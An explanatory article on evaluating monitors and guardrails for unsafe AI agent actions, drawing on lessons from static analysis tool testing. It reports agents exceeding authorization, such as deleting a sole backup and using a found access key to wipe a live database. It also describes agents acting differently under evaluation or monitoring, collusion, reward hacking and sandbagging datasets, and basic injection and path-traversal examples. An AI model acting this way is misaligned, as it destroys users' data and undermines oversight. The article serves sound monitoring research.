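# How to evaluate detectors of unsafe AI agent behavior, with lessons from the testing of static analysis tools

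## Agent monitors, static analysis tools and the four outcomes of a test

A detector of unsafe AI agent behavior is a program that examines what an AI system has done or is about to do, and flags actions that could cause harm. Companies use detectors because their AI systems now do far more work on real computers than any person could read through. To evaluate a detector, testers run it on cases whose correct answers they already know, and count its hits and errors. The public usually sees one or two percentages, such as the share of dangerous actions the detector caught.

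Static analysis tools are an older, similar kind of detector used in software security. They search program code for flaws that an attacker could use. Vendors, buyers and researchers have argued for about twenty years over what the percentages for these tools mean. Much of that argument, though not all, also applies to AI agents.

### An agent, its transcript and its monitor

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces text for someone to read, an agent can delete files, run code and log in to other services, so its mistakes have effects outside the conversation.

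In an invented session, a developer tells a coding agent that a server's disk is full and asks it to delete the temporary files. The agent lists the folder, finds 3 gigabytes of temporary files and deletes them. The disk is still nearly full, so the agent also deletes a 9-gigabyte file named customers_backup.tar, checks the free space and reports that the server has plenty of room again. That file was the only backup of the customer database, and nobody had asked the agent to delete it.

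The transcript of this session, also called a "trajectory" in papers, contains the developer's request, the agent's commands and their output, the closing message and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote between steps. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads transcripts or single actions and flags unsafe ones. A good monitor would flag the second deletion here but not the first, although the two commands differ only in a file name.

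Real agents fail in this way. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four destroyed that copy. The researchers call an action overeager when the agent is trying to do the job but goes beyond what the user authorized. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a more serious case at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent hit a credential problem in a test environment, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The hosting company later restored the data.

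A detector can stop an action only if it checks the action before it takes effect. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the monitors that leading AI companies use for agents doing internal work. These monitors read transcripts after the actions have taken effect and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers, which is too late to prevent damage such as the deletion of a backup. A guardrail is a monitor that can block an input or action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the guardrail for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Harmless actions such as reading a file run without a check. A language model checks riskier actions before they run, and if it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach.

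A guardrail has less evidence than a monitor of finished transcripts, because it has only the session so far and not what happens after the suspicious step. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages and the output of its tools from its guardrail's input, so that neither the agent's excuses nor hostile text in a file can influence the verdict. In the invented session, this guardrail would have the developer's request and the two deletion commands, but not the folder listing.

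Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. When a guardrail raises a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry, and when it misses an unsafe action, the backup is lost. An offline monitor cannot prevent that loss. Its false alarms waste a reviewer's time, and a miss means that nobody finds out what happened.

### What a static analysis tool does

A static analysis tool looks for security flaws in code without running it. Suppose a web shop lets visitors look up their orders by typing a name, and the program pastes whatever they type into a database query:

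`query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`

In an SQL injection, a visitor types text that the database treats as part of its query. Entering the name Smith returns Smith's orders, but entering `x' OR '1'='1` returns everyone's. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as a condition that is always true.

To find the flaw, the tool marks `name` as untrusted, because the value comes from outside the program, and traces it through assignments and function calls. If the value reaches the query without passing through a step that makes it harmless, the tool reports a vulnerability. The usual fix is to send the query and the name to the database separately, so the name can never run as part of the command.

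Tracing is also where these tools make errors. A tool that stops tracking a value partway through a long program misses a real flaw. False alarms are common enough that OWASP's *Benchmark*, a public test suite from a software security foundation, has many cases designed to trigger them. In these cases, untrusted text enters the program, but the code replaces it with a fixed, safe value before the query. A tool that checks only the entry point and the query will flag code that no attacker can exploit.

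### Four outcomes and three rates

Every case in a test of a detector ends in one of four ways. A true positive is an unsafe case that the detector flags, and a false negative is an unsafe case that it misses. A false positive is a safe case that it flags anyway, and a true negative is a safe case that it lets pass. Suppose a tester has 100 transcripts, 20 of which contain an unsafe action, and a monitor produces these counts:

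| | Unsafe transcripts | Safe transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 23 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags: 15 / (15 + 5) = 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe cases that it flags: 8 / (8 + 72) = 10%.
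- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact unsafe: 15 / (15 + 8), or about 65%.

One rate alone is not enough to judge a detector. OWASP points out that a tool would find every vulnerability if it flagged every line of code, and would never raise a false alarm if it reported nothing. The tool would be useless in either case. The share of correct verdicts is no better as a summary, because a monitor that never flagged anything would get 80 of 100 transcripts right, compared with 87 for the monitor in the table.

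Between those extremes, fewer misses tend to come with more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the miss rate and false alarm rate of 22 language models used as monitors and found this trade-off across most of them.

Recall and the false alarm rate each use a single column of the table. Precision uses both columns, so it also depends on the share of test cases that are unsafe, and it falls when unsafe cases are rarer than the 20 in 100 assumed here.

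Anthropic tested its guardrail on 52 real overeager actions. It let through 17% of them, about nine, so its recall was 83%. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, it blocked about 40, a false alarm rate of 0.4%. These results do not give the guardrail's precision, which is the share of its blocks that are justified, because the two sets are separate and their sizes do not show how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary work.

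### Why the two can be compared

Both kinds of detector look for rare faults that have little in common with one another. Anthropic says its test has few real cases because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. The company's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. No single pattern in the text of the commands covers both. Vulnerabilities vary in the same way. Whether code is open to SQL injection depends on where data flows, but a weak encryption algorithm is a flaw regardless of the data's source.

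People also use published rates to decide whether to rely on these detectors. In August 2026 Anthropic made its guardrail the default on several of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the guardrail blocked 89% of them. The 89% is a recall, like the earlier 83%, but it was measured on planted commands meant to be plainly dangerous, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that the guardrail improved. Buyers of static analysis tools face the same problem when they compare scores from different sets of programs.

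The most fundamental similarity between agent monitors and static analysis tools is that neither has a complete list of the faults it should find. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a large program contains. Researchers at OpenAI write that some agent failures, the "unknown unknowns", appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real-world use. Yang and colleagues write that the key obstacle to measuring monitors is the lack of reliably labeled data.

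This gap makes recall much harder to estimate than precision. A tester can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flags, but computing recall also requires knowing which unsafe cases the detector missed, and in real use no one has looked at those cases. Testers therefore plant faults or collect known ones, so a published recall is always measured on a particular collection.

### Where the comparison breaks down

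Scanning code does not change it, although its programmers may later rewrite it to silence a warning. An agent's next action, however, depends on its input, which can include signs of a test or a monitor. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behavior in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review of the evidence. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid giving such signs by starting their tests from real coding sessions. This mostly worked. In 900 tests, no model stated outright that it was under evaluation, though one speculated that a locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism".

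*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on how much this changes behavior mixed, and cites one set of experiments in which reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. Telling agents that someone is watching has had odder effects. In the market experiments of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), it generally reduced collusion only marginally, and agents with an implicit prompt to collude did so significantly more when told that their thoughts would be monitored. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents whose instructions mentioned a human auditor reviewing their group chat posted twice as much about their own tasks, mostly to report a problem with a test, perhaps because an audited chat looks like the right place for complaints.

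These results mean that recall measured on transcripts from agents that suspected a test, or did not know about a monitor, may not hold for the same agents in daily use. None of the results provides a correction factor for this difference.

The second difference is in how to check whether a flag was right. A tester can often prove that a vulnerability is real by exploiting it, for example by typing the malicious name into the web shop and seeing everyone's orders appear. No such experiment exists for the deleted backup, because the command works the same whether or not the developer wanted it. If the developer had written "and delete the old backups too", the same command on the same file would have been safe, and a flag on it would have been a false positive.

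Qu and colleagues build this into their definition. An action is overeager if it falls outside what the prompt authorizes, "explicitly or implicitly", and also changes something or reads a sensitive location. It is hard for both monitors and people to judge what a prompt implicitly authorizes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its guardrail had correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, one user had said to clean up a proposed code change, and the guardrail treated this as permission for a forced overwrite of the repository's history.

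Lastly, a static analysis tool will normally report the same findings when run twice on the same code with the same settings, but a monitor built on a language model may not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used the same judge model to assess each of 774 agent runs eight times, with identical input. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreement on the other 69 was over whether an agent had claimed to have finished a review or had only failed to mention the gaps. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found much more instability, with 21.2% of individual outcomes changing on an identical rerun, but its judge was choosing the better of two answers, and the rate for safety flags could well differ.

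The wording of the monitor's instructions also affects its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, as certified by three annotators. The rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts on the same transcripts, beyond the changes seen in identical reruns, and some of those transcripts were clear-cut cases. A larger judge model showed no flips beyond those seen in reruns, so this weakness may shrink as monitors improve.

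Rates computed over hundreds of cases vary less than single verdicts. In the overclaiming study, the headline rates moved by less than one percentage point when the researchers resampled the verdicts. That stability is less helpful for a guardrail, which may get only one chance to stop a given deletion. Rates are also less stable in small tests. Among the 20 unsafe transcripts in the table above, one changed verdict moves recall by five percentage points.

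## Static analysis tools tested on written examples and on real vulnerabilities

Testers of static analysis tools can write flawed code on purpose or collect real programs with published vulnerabilities. Tools that find most of the flaws in the written examples can miss nearly all of the real vulnerabilities, and the tool that ranks first on one test can rank last on the other.

### How a synthetic suite is built

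A synthetic test case is a short program written by hand or generated from a template to contain one flaw. Suites of such cases go back at least to the mid-2000s, when Tim Newsham and Brian Chess built a prototype benchmark for source code analyzers. Around the same time, Kratkiewicz and Lippmann wrote 291 small C programs covering buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Each program came in a correct version and three versions that overran the buffer by a small, moderate or large distance. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, by the testing team of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this work.

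The best-known suite for C and Java is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency created. Its first version had about 60,000 cases covering 177 weakness types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. Each case has a flawed variant and a fixed one. In an SQL injection case, for example, only the flawed variant would put a visitor's text into the query. The same pair can appear again with the text passing through a loop, a condition or a second function, which shows how much complexity a tool can handle.

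Each case in the OWASP Benchmark is a Java servlet, a small program that answers web requests, with either one real flaw or one harmless imitation of a flaw. An early release had about 21,000 cases. Version 1.2 has 2,740, of which 1,415 are exploitable and 1,325 are not.

### Three properties that NIST could not combine

Since 2008 NIST has organized a series of Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE). Its team supplies the programs, toolmakers run their own tools on them, and the team analyzes part of the output. After the fifth round, SATE V, the team set out what an ideal test would need. The code should be as complex as real software. There should be enough flaws, of enough types, for the results to be statistically meaningful. Testers should also know where every flaw is. SATE V had three kinds of test, and each had only two of these properties:

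| Test in SATE V | Realistic code | Enough cases | Known flaw locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published vulnerabilities in those programs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juliet | No | Yes | Yes |

The whole programs were Asterisk, a telephone system with over 500,000 lines of code, and Wireshark, a network analyzer with more than 2 million. The team could not compute recall because it had no complete list of the flaws in these programs. It estimated precision by drawing 879 warnings at random and judging them by hand.

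For the second test, the team used real vulnerabilities from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public register of security flaws, that had been found in the same two programs. Experts could work out where these flaws were, so the team could compute recall, but this work took a long time and produced few cases. The team could not compute precision, because a warning that matches no registered vulnerability may still point to an unreported flaw.

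Juliet has plenty of cases and precise labels, but its programs are much simpler than real ones. It also has about as much sound code as flawed code, so a tool that flagged everything would have a precision of about 50%. NIST therefore used a stricter measure called discrimination. It credits a tool with finding a flaw only if the tool doesn't also flag the fixed variant, so a tool that flags everything gets zero.

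Many tools did poorly even on Juliet. The NIST team reports results for eight unnamed C and C++ tools. The tools found between 2% and 56% of the flaws in the weakness types that each one looks for. The tool that found 56% covered just 9% of the types in the suite. Recall was generally higher on Juliet than on the published vulnerabilities, but one of the three tools that the team compared in detail did better on the published ones.

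### Seven Java tools on both kinds of test

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*. From 161 tools, they kept seven that were free, maintained, documented and usable from a command line. They ran these on the OWASP Benchmark and on 165 real vulnerabilities from the CVE register, each in a version of an open-source program known to contain it. A tool got credit for a real vulnerability only if it flagged the right method (a named block of Java code) and reported the right kind of flaw, which the researchers confirmed by hand.

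For the OWASP Benchmark, they state recall for only one tool, Insider, at 23.9%. The figure they give for every tool is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 alone gives only a lower limit on recall. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1). For example, an F1 of 84.4% means that recall is at least 73%. The table gives this lower limit for the other six tools.

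| Tool | F1 on OWASP Benchmark | Recall on OWASP Benchmark | Real vulnerabilities found, of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | at least 73% | 1 (0.6%) |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | at least 70% | 17 (10.3%) |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | at least 66% | 9 (5.5%) |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | at least 32% | 11 (6.7%) |
| Horusec | 29.7% | at least 17% | 21 (12.7%) |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | at least 15% | 9 (5.5%) |
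| Insider | 13.9% | 23.9% | 4 (2.4%) |

Horusec, the best single tool, detected 12.7% of the 165 real vulnerabilities, and the seven tools together detected 48, or 29.1%. The 12.7% is the study's most quoted number, and it is easy to misread because the abstract says that the selected tools can detect only 12.7%, which sounds like a total for all seven.

Contrast had the best score on the OWASP Benchmark but found only one real vulnerability. Horusec ranked fifth on the benchmark and first on real code. Across all seven tools, the rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without Contrast, it rises to about 0.5. With so few tools, one extreme case determines whether the benchmark ranking looks worthless or moderately useful.

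The gap between the tests could arise because the real programs are harder to analyze, or because they contain different kinds of flaw, since the OWASP Benchmark covers 11 weakness types and the real set covers 37. Path traversal flaws help to separate these explanations because they occur in both sets. They let a visitor reach files outside the folder that the program meant to share, by supplying a file name containing "../", which means "go up one folder". CodeQL and FindSecurityBugs found every path traversal flaw in the OWASP Benchmark but only 16.7% of the real ones. The type of flaw is the same, so the difference must come from the surrounding code.

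The study includes an OWASP case in which the program reads a value from a cookie, adds it to a folder name and opens the resulting file, all within one method. It also includes a real vulnerability from 2018, in which one method receives a path, cleans it up inadequately and stores it in an object. Another method later reads the stored path and uses it to locate a file. To find this flaw, a tool has to connect the two methods through the stored value and recognize that the clean-up is inadequate. Deleting "../" from "..././", for example, leaves "../", so an attacker can get around that fix. CodeQL's standard rule, however, treats a path as safe after any check.

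### What counts as finding a vulnerability

Real programs also raise a scoring problem that a servlet with one flaw mostly avoids. A tool may put a warning in the right file but describe a different flaw, and testers must decide whether that counts as finding the vulnerability. Li and colleagues tried several scoring rules. When any warning in a vulnerable file counted, Semgrep did best, finding 60 of the 165 vulnerabilities. When the warning had to be in the right method and name the right flaw, Semgrep found 9.

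In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) ran five free tools and one commercial tool on 27 C and C++ programs with 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known vulnerabilities. Of these vulnerabilities, 111 came from an existing collection whose makers had put old, published flaws back into newer versions of the programs. The other 81 were in the versions where they originally occurred.

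A tool could get credit for flagging any one of the functions affected by a vulnerability, or it could have to flag them all. Separately, it could have to name the right class of flaw or not. This gives four scoring rules, and the best tool, the commercial one, missed this share of the vulnerabilities under each:

| | Any class of flaw | Right class of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One affected function is enough | 47% | 70% |
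| All affected functions required | 64% | 80% |

The widely cited range of 47% to 80% therefore comes from one tool under four rules, not from comparing the best and worst tools. The five free tools missed more.

Scoring tools by whether they flag the right function is a compromise. Tools usually flag the place where a flaw would cause trouble, which may be some distance from the programmer's mistake. In one function with an arithmetic overflow on its third line, three tools flagged later lines where the bad result could do damage, and none flagged the third line. Requiring the exact line would have counted these useful warnings as misses. But scoring by function can give tools too much credit, because a tool that flags many functions will hit some vulnerable ones by luck.

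Luck probably explains part of the benefit of combining tools. Under the most lenient rule, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool alone, but it also flagged an additional 15% of all functions. Flagging that many extra functions at random would have found perhaps half as many additional vulnerabilities. (The paper's summary gives the gain from combining tools as 21 to 34 percentage points, but its detailed results show that these are numbers of vulnerabilities, equal to about 11 to 18 points.) Even the best combinations missed between 30% and 69% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the rule.

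The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. Lipp and colleagues tested the free tools Cppcheck and Flawfinder on real programs, and Flawfinder won. They cite a study by Kaur and Nayyar in which Cppcheck won on Juliet, a synthetic suite. But Cppcheck also won when D'Abruzzo Pereira and Vieira used real vulnerabilities, with 83.5% to Flawfinder's 36.2%. They counted a vulnerability as found if the tool flagged anything in the affected file. So some of the disagreement between synthetic and real tests may come from how testers count a hit.

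Detection also depends on the type of flaw. In 2015, Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi tested three commercial tools on Juliet and on two open-source programs. According to Lipp and colleagues' summary, the tools did not differ significantly in overall performance, but some types of flaw were much easier to detect than others. A tool's average score on a test suite therefore depends on how many cases of each type the suite contains.

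### The repaired program as a test for false alarms

A list of published vulnerabilities contains only unsafe cases, so it can show what a tool misses but not how often it raises false alarms. For safe cases, testers can use the versions in which developers repaired the flaws. The flawed and repaired versions often differ by only a few lines. If the tool gives the same warning for both, it was probably reacting to something other than the flaw, such as a risky function that remains after the repair.

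Li and colleagues ran all seven tools on the repaired programs. Horusec repeated 6 of its 21 correct findings there, CodeQL 5 of 11, Semgrep 4 of 9 and SonarQube 5 of 9. FindSecurityBugs had the second-highest recall, but it repeated 16 of its 17 correct findings, so it distinguished the flawed version from the repaired one in only one case. Insider and Contrast did not distinguish them in any case.

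Combining tools looks much less useful on this test. The best group of four found 45 vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as Horusec alone, but it still reported 30 of them after the repair. It therefore distinguished the vulnerable and repaired versions in 15 cases, the same number as Horusec.

A warning repeated after the repair may be correct, because the repair may be incomplete or the same method may contain a second flaw of the same kind. The test is deliberately hard, because repaired code looks more like a real flaw than almost any other code does. It shows whether a tool recognizes the flaw itself, but not the false alarm rate a developer would see on ordinary code.

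### Tools built on language models

All of these studies predate scanners that use large language models. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, tested 15 scanners, most of them language models that could search and read the code in several steps. Despite its name, the benchmark consists of 26 small Python applications that their authors made vulnerable on purpose, for teaching and for hacking contests. Pellew and Raza labeled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, plus 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. Some of the results were:

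| Scanner | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialized security product | 80.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 49.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General language model | 49.1% | 77.4% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General language model | 26.3% | 92.7% |
| Semgrep | Rule-based tool | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Snyk | Rule-based tool | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialized, built on a language model | 7.7% | 60.5% |
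| SonarQube | Rule-based tool | 6.5% | 61.1% |

All ten general-purpose models had higher recall than all three rule-based tools. The gap was large even for flaws that rule-based tools have looked for from the start, such as SQL injection, where recall was 95% for the language models and 32% for the rule-based tools.

These numbers should be treated with some caution, partly because Kolega.Dev is Pellew and Raza's own product. They disclose this, and they published their labels and raw results so that others can check them. The applications are public, so the language models may have been trained on them, and perhaps on descriptions of their flaws. Some labels also disadvantage rule-based tools. Pellew and Raza count a missing login check as a vulnerability even where the teaching application omits it by design, and the absence of a check is hard to express as a pattern in the code.

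The applications also have one labeled vulnerability per 30 lines of code, compared with one known vulnerability per 6,000 lines in the programs that Lipp and colleagues used. RealVuln is good evidence that language models understand code that defeats pattern matching, but much weaker evidence of how they would do in a large program with few flaws.

### Are published vulnerabilities unusually hard to find?

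The low recall on real vulnerabilities might be unfair to the tools, because real programs may contain types of flaw that a tool was never meant to find. NIST's count for Juliet avoids this problem by considering only the types a tool covers, and the Java study has the data for a similar calculation. Li and colleagues first set aside 24 vulnerabilities that they considered hard for any static analysis, such as those in which an attacker exhausts a server's memory. They then compared what each tool found with what it should have found according to its documented rules. Horusec found 21 of 107, or about 20%, and the other six tools found smaller shares. CodeQL found 11 of 140.

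Missing rules thus explain little of the gap. Of the 117 vulnerabilities that all seven tools missed, only 3 were of a type for which no tool had a rule. However, a tool can have a rule for a type of vulnerability and still miss it. Horusec's three rules for path traversal match only particular fixed expressions in the code, and they found none of the path traversal flaws in the OWASP Benchmark.

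The makeup of the real set had a larger effect, because 38 of its 165 vulnerabilities came from a single library, jackson-databind. All 38 involved the same type of flaw, and no tool found any of them. Without that library, recall would have been 16.5% instead of 12.7% for Horusec and 38% instead of 29% for all seven tools together, which is still low.

A more serious objection is that the CVE register leaves out flaws that programmers find and fix before release. Suppose that programmers write 100 flaws, and that their analyzer finds 60, which they fix before release. Outsiders later discover and publish 20 of the remaining 40. Testing the same analyzer on those 20 would give a recall of zero, although it found 60% of all the flaws. Real cases will be less extreme, because projects use different tools and do not fix everything. But the effect is unlikely to be negligible, since Lipp and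 colleagues cite a survey of 168,214 open-source projects in which 77% used at least one static analysis tool.

Testing on published flaws also creates a bias in the other direction, because someone has already found those flaws, and the ones nobody has found yet may be harder for tools too. One way to avoid both problems is to have experts search a program from scratch and then check which of their findings the tools also report. Kupsch and Miller did this in 2009, and the tools found simple programming mistakes but none of the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code or its design.

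No study here measures either bias, so recall on published vulnerabilities can't be converted into recall on all flaws. Which kind of recall matters depends on the buyer. A company that already scans its code and wants to know what another tool would add mostly cares about flaws that got past earlier checks, and published vulnerabilities are a reasonable sample of those. A company with no checks would probably see higher recall than in these studies, at least for simple mistakes.

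### What synthetic suites are still good for

Synthetic suites remain in use partly because real cases take so much work to collect. Li and colleagues spent 13.5 person-months building their set of 165 vulnerabilities and another 3 checking it, or about two working days per case. Whoever writes a synthetic case knows the answer before any tool runs, so a script can score thousands of results, and nobody has to search a million lines of code to find out what a tool missed. Synthetic suites do contain some errors. A later version of Juliet corrected several, and users have disputed some of the OWASP labels.

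Small cases also make failures easier to explain. When a tool misses a vulnerability in a large program, it may have lost track of the data, skipped a file, misinterpreted a safety check or run out of time. A miss in a ten-line program has few possible causes. The OWASP cases showed, for example, that Insider had no rule for path traversal, although its makers claimed that it covered OWASP's list of the top ten web risks. Developers can also rerun small cases after every change to a tool, and a case that starts failing points to what the change broke.

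For this purpose, a failure is more informative than a success. A tool that can't follow a value through one method won't follow it through five, but a tool that can follow it through one may still fail with five. This reasoning applies to a single ability but not to a total score. Horusec, for example, failed most of the OWASP Benchmark but found more real vulnerabilities than any other tool in the study.

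NIST planned to get all three properties at once in its sixth round by planting flaws in real programs. Earlier attempts had each fallen short. One project inserted ready-made flawed snippets unrelated to the surrounding program. A tool called LAVA could insert thousands of flaws in minutes, but they were of only a few related types, and inserting them changed how data moved through the program. Another tool, EvilCoder, removed existing safety checks, which is closer to how real flaws arise, but it supplied no inputs to prove that the resulting flaws could cause harm.

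The NIST team therefore chose a slower method. Software would search a program for safe places that could become unsafe, and for inputs that reach them. A person would then rewrite the code there, imitating patterns from published vulnerabilities and leaving the program's normal flow of data largely intact. Finally, a test would confirm that the new flaw made the program misbehave. The locations of these planted flaws are known, and earlier checks have not already removed the easy ones. Their realism depends on how well the people who plant them can imitate programmers' accidental mistakes.

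## Where test transcripts of unsafe agent behavior come from

Testers of agent monitors can have a language model write unsafe transcripts, record agents in test environments, or search through sessions from real use. Each of NIST's SATE V tests lacked realistic code, enough cases or known flaw locations, and each source of transcripts has a similar gap:

| Source of transcripts | Realistic | Enough unsafe cases | Known labels |
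|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Recorded in a test environment | Partly | Yes, if testers provoke the behavior | Mostly, after review |
| Found in real use | Yes | Rarely | No |

### Transcripts written by a language model

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 transcripts of about nine turns each, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. A language model made up every session, including the users' requests, the agents' commands and the tools' output.

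The researchers first sorted dangers by where the danger comes from (8 categories), how the agent goes wrong (14) and what harm follows (10). For each transcript, their software picked a combination of these categories and some tools from a pool of 2,084. A planning program then set the user's task, the steps, the point where the danger appears and whether the session would end safely. Other programs wrote out the session step by step. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay $150 to a supplier. The agent looks up the account, which is in another company's name, and sends the money anyway.

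The same plan can produce a pair of transcripts, an unsafe one in which the agent mishandles the danger and a safe one in which the danger is absent or the agent handles it properly.

Automatic checks removed transcripts with malformed tool calls. A language model then screened out implausible sessions and those whose label did not fit the agent's behavior. Finally, five of the researchers checked all 1,000 transcripts, with two people reading each one. They changed only 5 of the safe/unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to the finer labels for the type of danger. The safe/unsafe labels are therefore probably reliable, though agreeing with a proposed label is easier than choosing one from scratch.

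Three graduate students who work on agent safety each rated the realism of 50 transcripts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.09. User requests scored lowest, at 4.02, probably because models put all the background into one message, whereas real users often write something shorter and add details later. The ratings show that single transcripts look plausible, but not that people would mistake them for real ones, since the students rated only generated transcripts. The ratings also can't show whether the collection has the same mix of dangers as real use, and Li, Luo and colleagues warn against assuming that it does.

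Some evidence suggests that ATBench's generated transcripts resemble real ones in ways that matter. The researchers trained a small model on 2,000 more transcripts from the same generator, and its accuracy on R-Judge, an older test they describe as built from real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. This is a good argument for training monitors on generated transcripts, but it does not show that the monitor with the best ATBench score would also be the best on real sessions.

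Another approach is to edit a safe transcript so that the agent makes a mistake. In *HINTBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied failures that happen without an attacker, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact. A model proposed one to three places where the agent in a safe session could go wrong, and the researchers' software rewrote those steps and then the rest of the session to match. Testers therefore know which steps contain the mistakes. Three people reviewed each of 1,147 candidates, and the researchers kept only transcripts that all three accepted. This makes the labels more certain, but it removes cases that people disagree about, which are probably hard for monitors too.

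HINTBench also has 60 cases based on a company's internal audits of office agents, with details rewritten to protect confidential information. The guardrail ShieldAgent had an F1 of about 78% on these cases and 53% on the 536 synthetic transcripts, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. On the audit-based cases, it was level with the best general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues caution that 60 cases are too few for a stable ranking. The share of unsafe cases also differs between the two sets, which affects F1. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rankings on synthetic transcripts will hold on real ones.

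### AutoMonitor-Bench and its miss rates

AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, contains 1,505 pairs of responses, or 3,010 in total. In each pair, one response to a request is harmless and the other misbehaves. The requests are mostly questions, programming tasks and reasoning problems, so the benchmark has more in common with chatbot output than with long sessions of tool use. It covers three kinds of misbehavior:

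- Safety and permission violations include complying with harmful requests and writing insecure code. The researchers took these pairs from existing datasets.
- Sycophancy means giving in to someone's opinion instead of working out the right answer. The researchers added hints such as "I'm certain that the answer is D" to questions with known answers. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.
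- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole to appear successful. The researchers created temptations, such as telling the model that an automated reviewer reads its notes, and kept a case only if two reviewers agreed that the model had taken advantage.

The labels on the sycophancy cases are unusually reliable, because the researchers know both that the answer is wrong and that the hint caused the error. For the gaming cases, Yang and colleagues chose situations they could verify over ones that occur naturally, because when a model fails without any prompting, it is often impossible to tell whether it was gaming the task or was unable to do it.

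The 22 monitors they tested were fairly inexpensive models, with miss rates from under 10% to about 70%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had some of the lowest miss rates, while GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast had a better balance between misses and false alarms. Exact figures are available for four models that gave a simple yes or no:

| Monitor | Missed safety violations | Missed sycophancy | Missed gaming | All misses | All false alarms |
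|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 36% | 32% |

These models are old, and newer ones may do much better, but the differences between columns are more likely to last. In a test with only safety violations, DeepSeek-V3 would look almost perfect and GPT-4o mini would look very poor, although GPT-4o mini was slightly better at detecting sycophancy.

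### Transcripts recorded in test environments

Testers can also run a real agent on a computer where it can do no lasting damage. The commands are really executed, the outputs come from real software, and testers can check what happened. For example, when Qu and colleagues had agents tidy a folder that held the only copy of some credentials, anyone could check afterwards whether the copy still existed.

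The tasks and surroundings are still artificial. The "production" credentials in such a folder don't give access to anything, and no real person depends on them. An agent may detect this and behave differently.

Serious misbehavior is also rare, so testers often instruct an agent to misbehave rather than wait for it to happen. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had started using language models to watch for behavior that could distort its test results, but had no labeled data to check whether these monitors worked. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on METR's own test tasks, including unprompted misbehavior, misbehavior that METR asked for, and runs that it confirmed to be harmless. Most of the labels concern reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task properly, and sandbagging,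 where it deliberately does worse than it could. A monitor that detects both could still miss other unsafe actions, such as deleting a backup.

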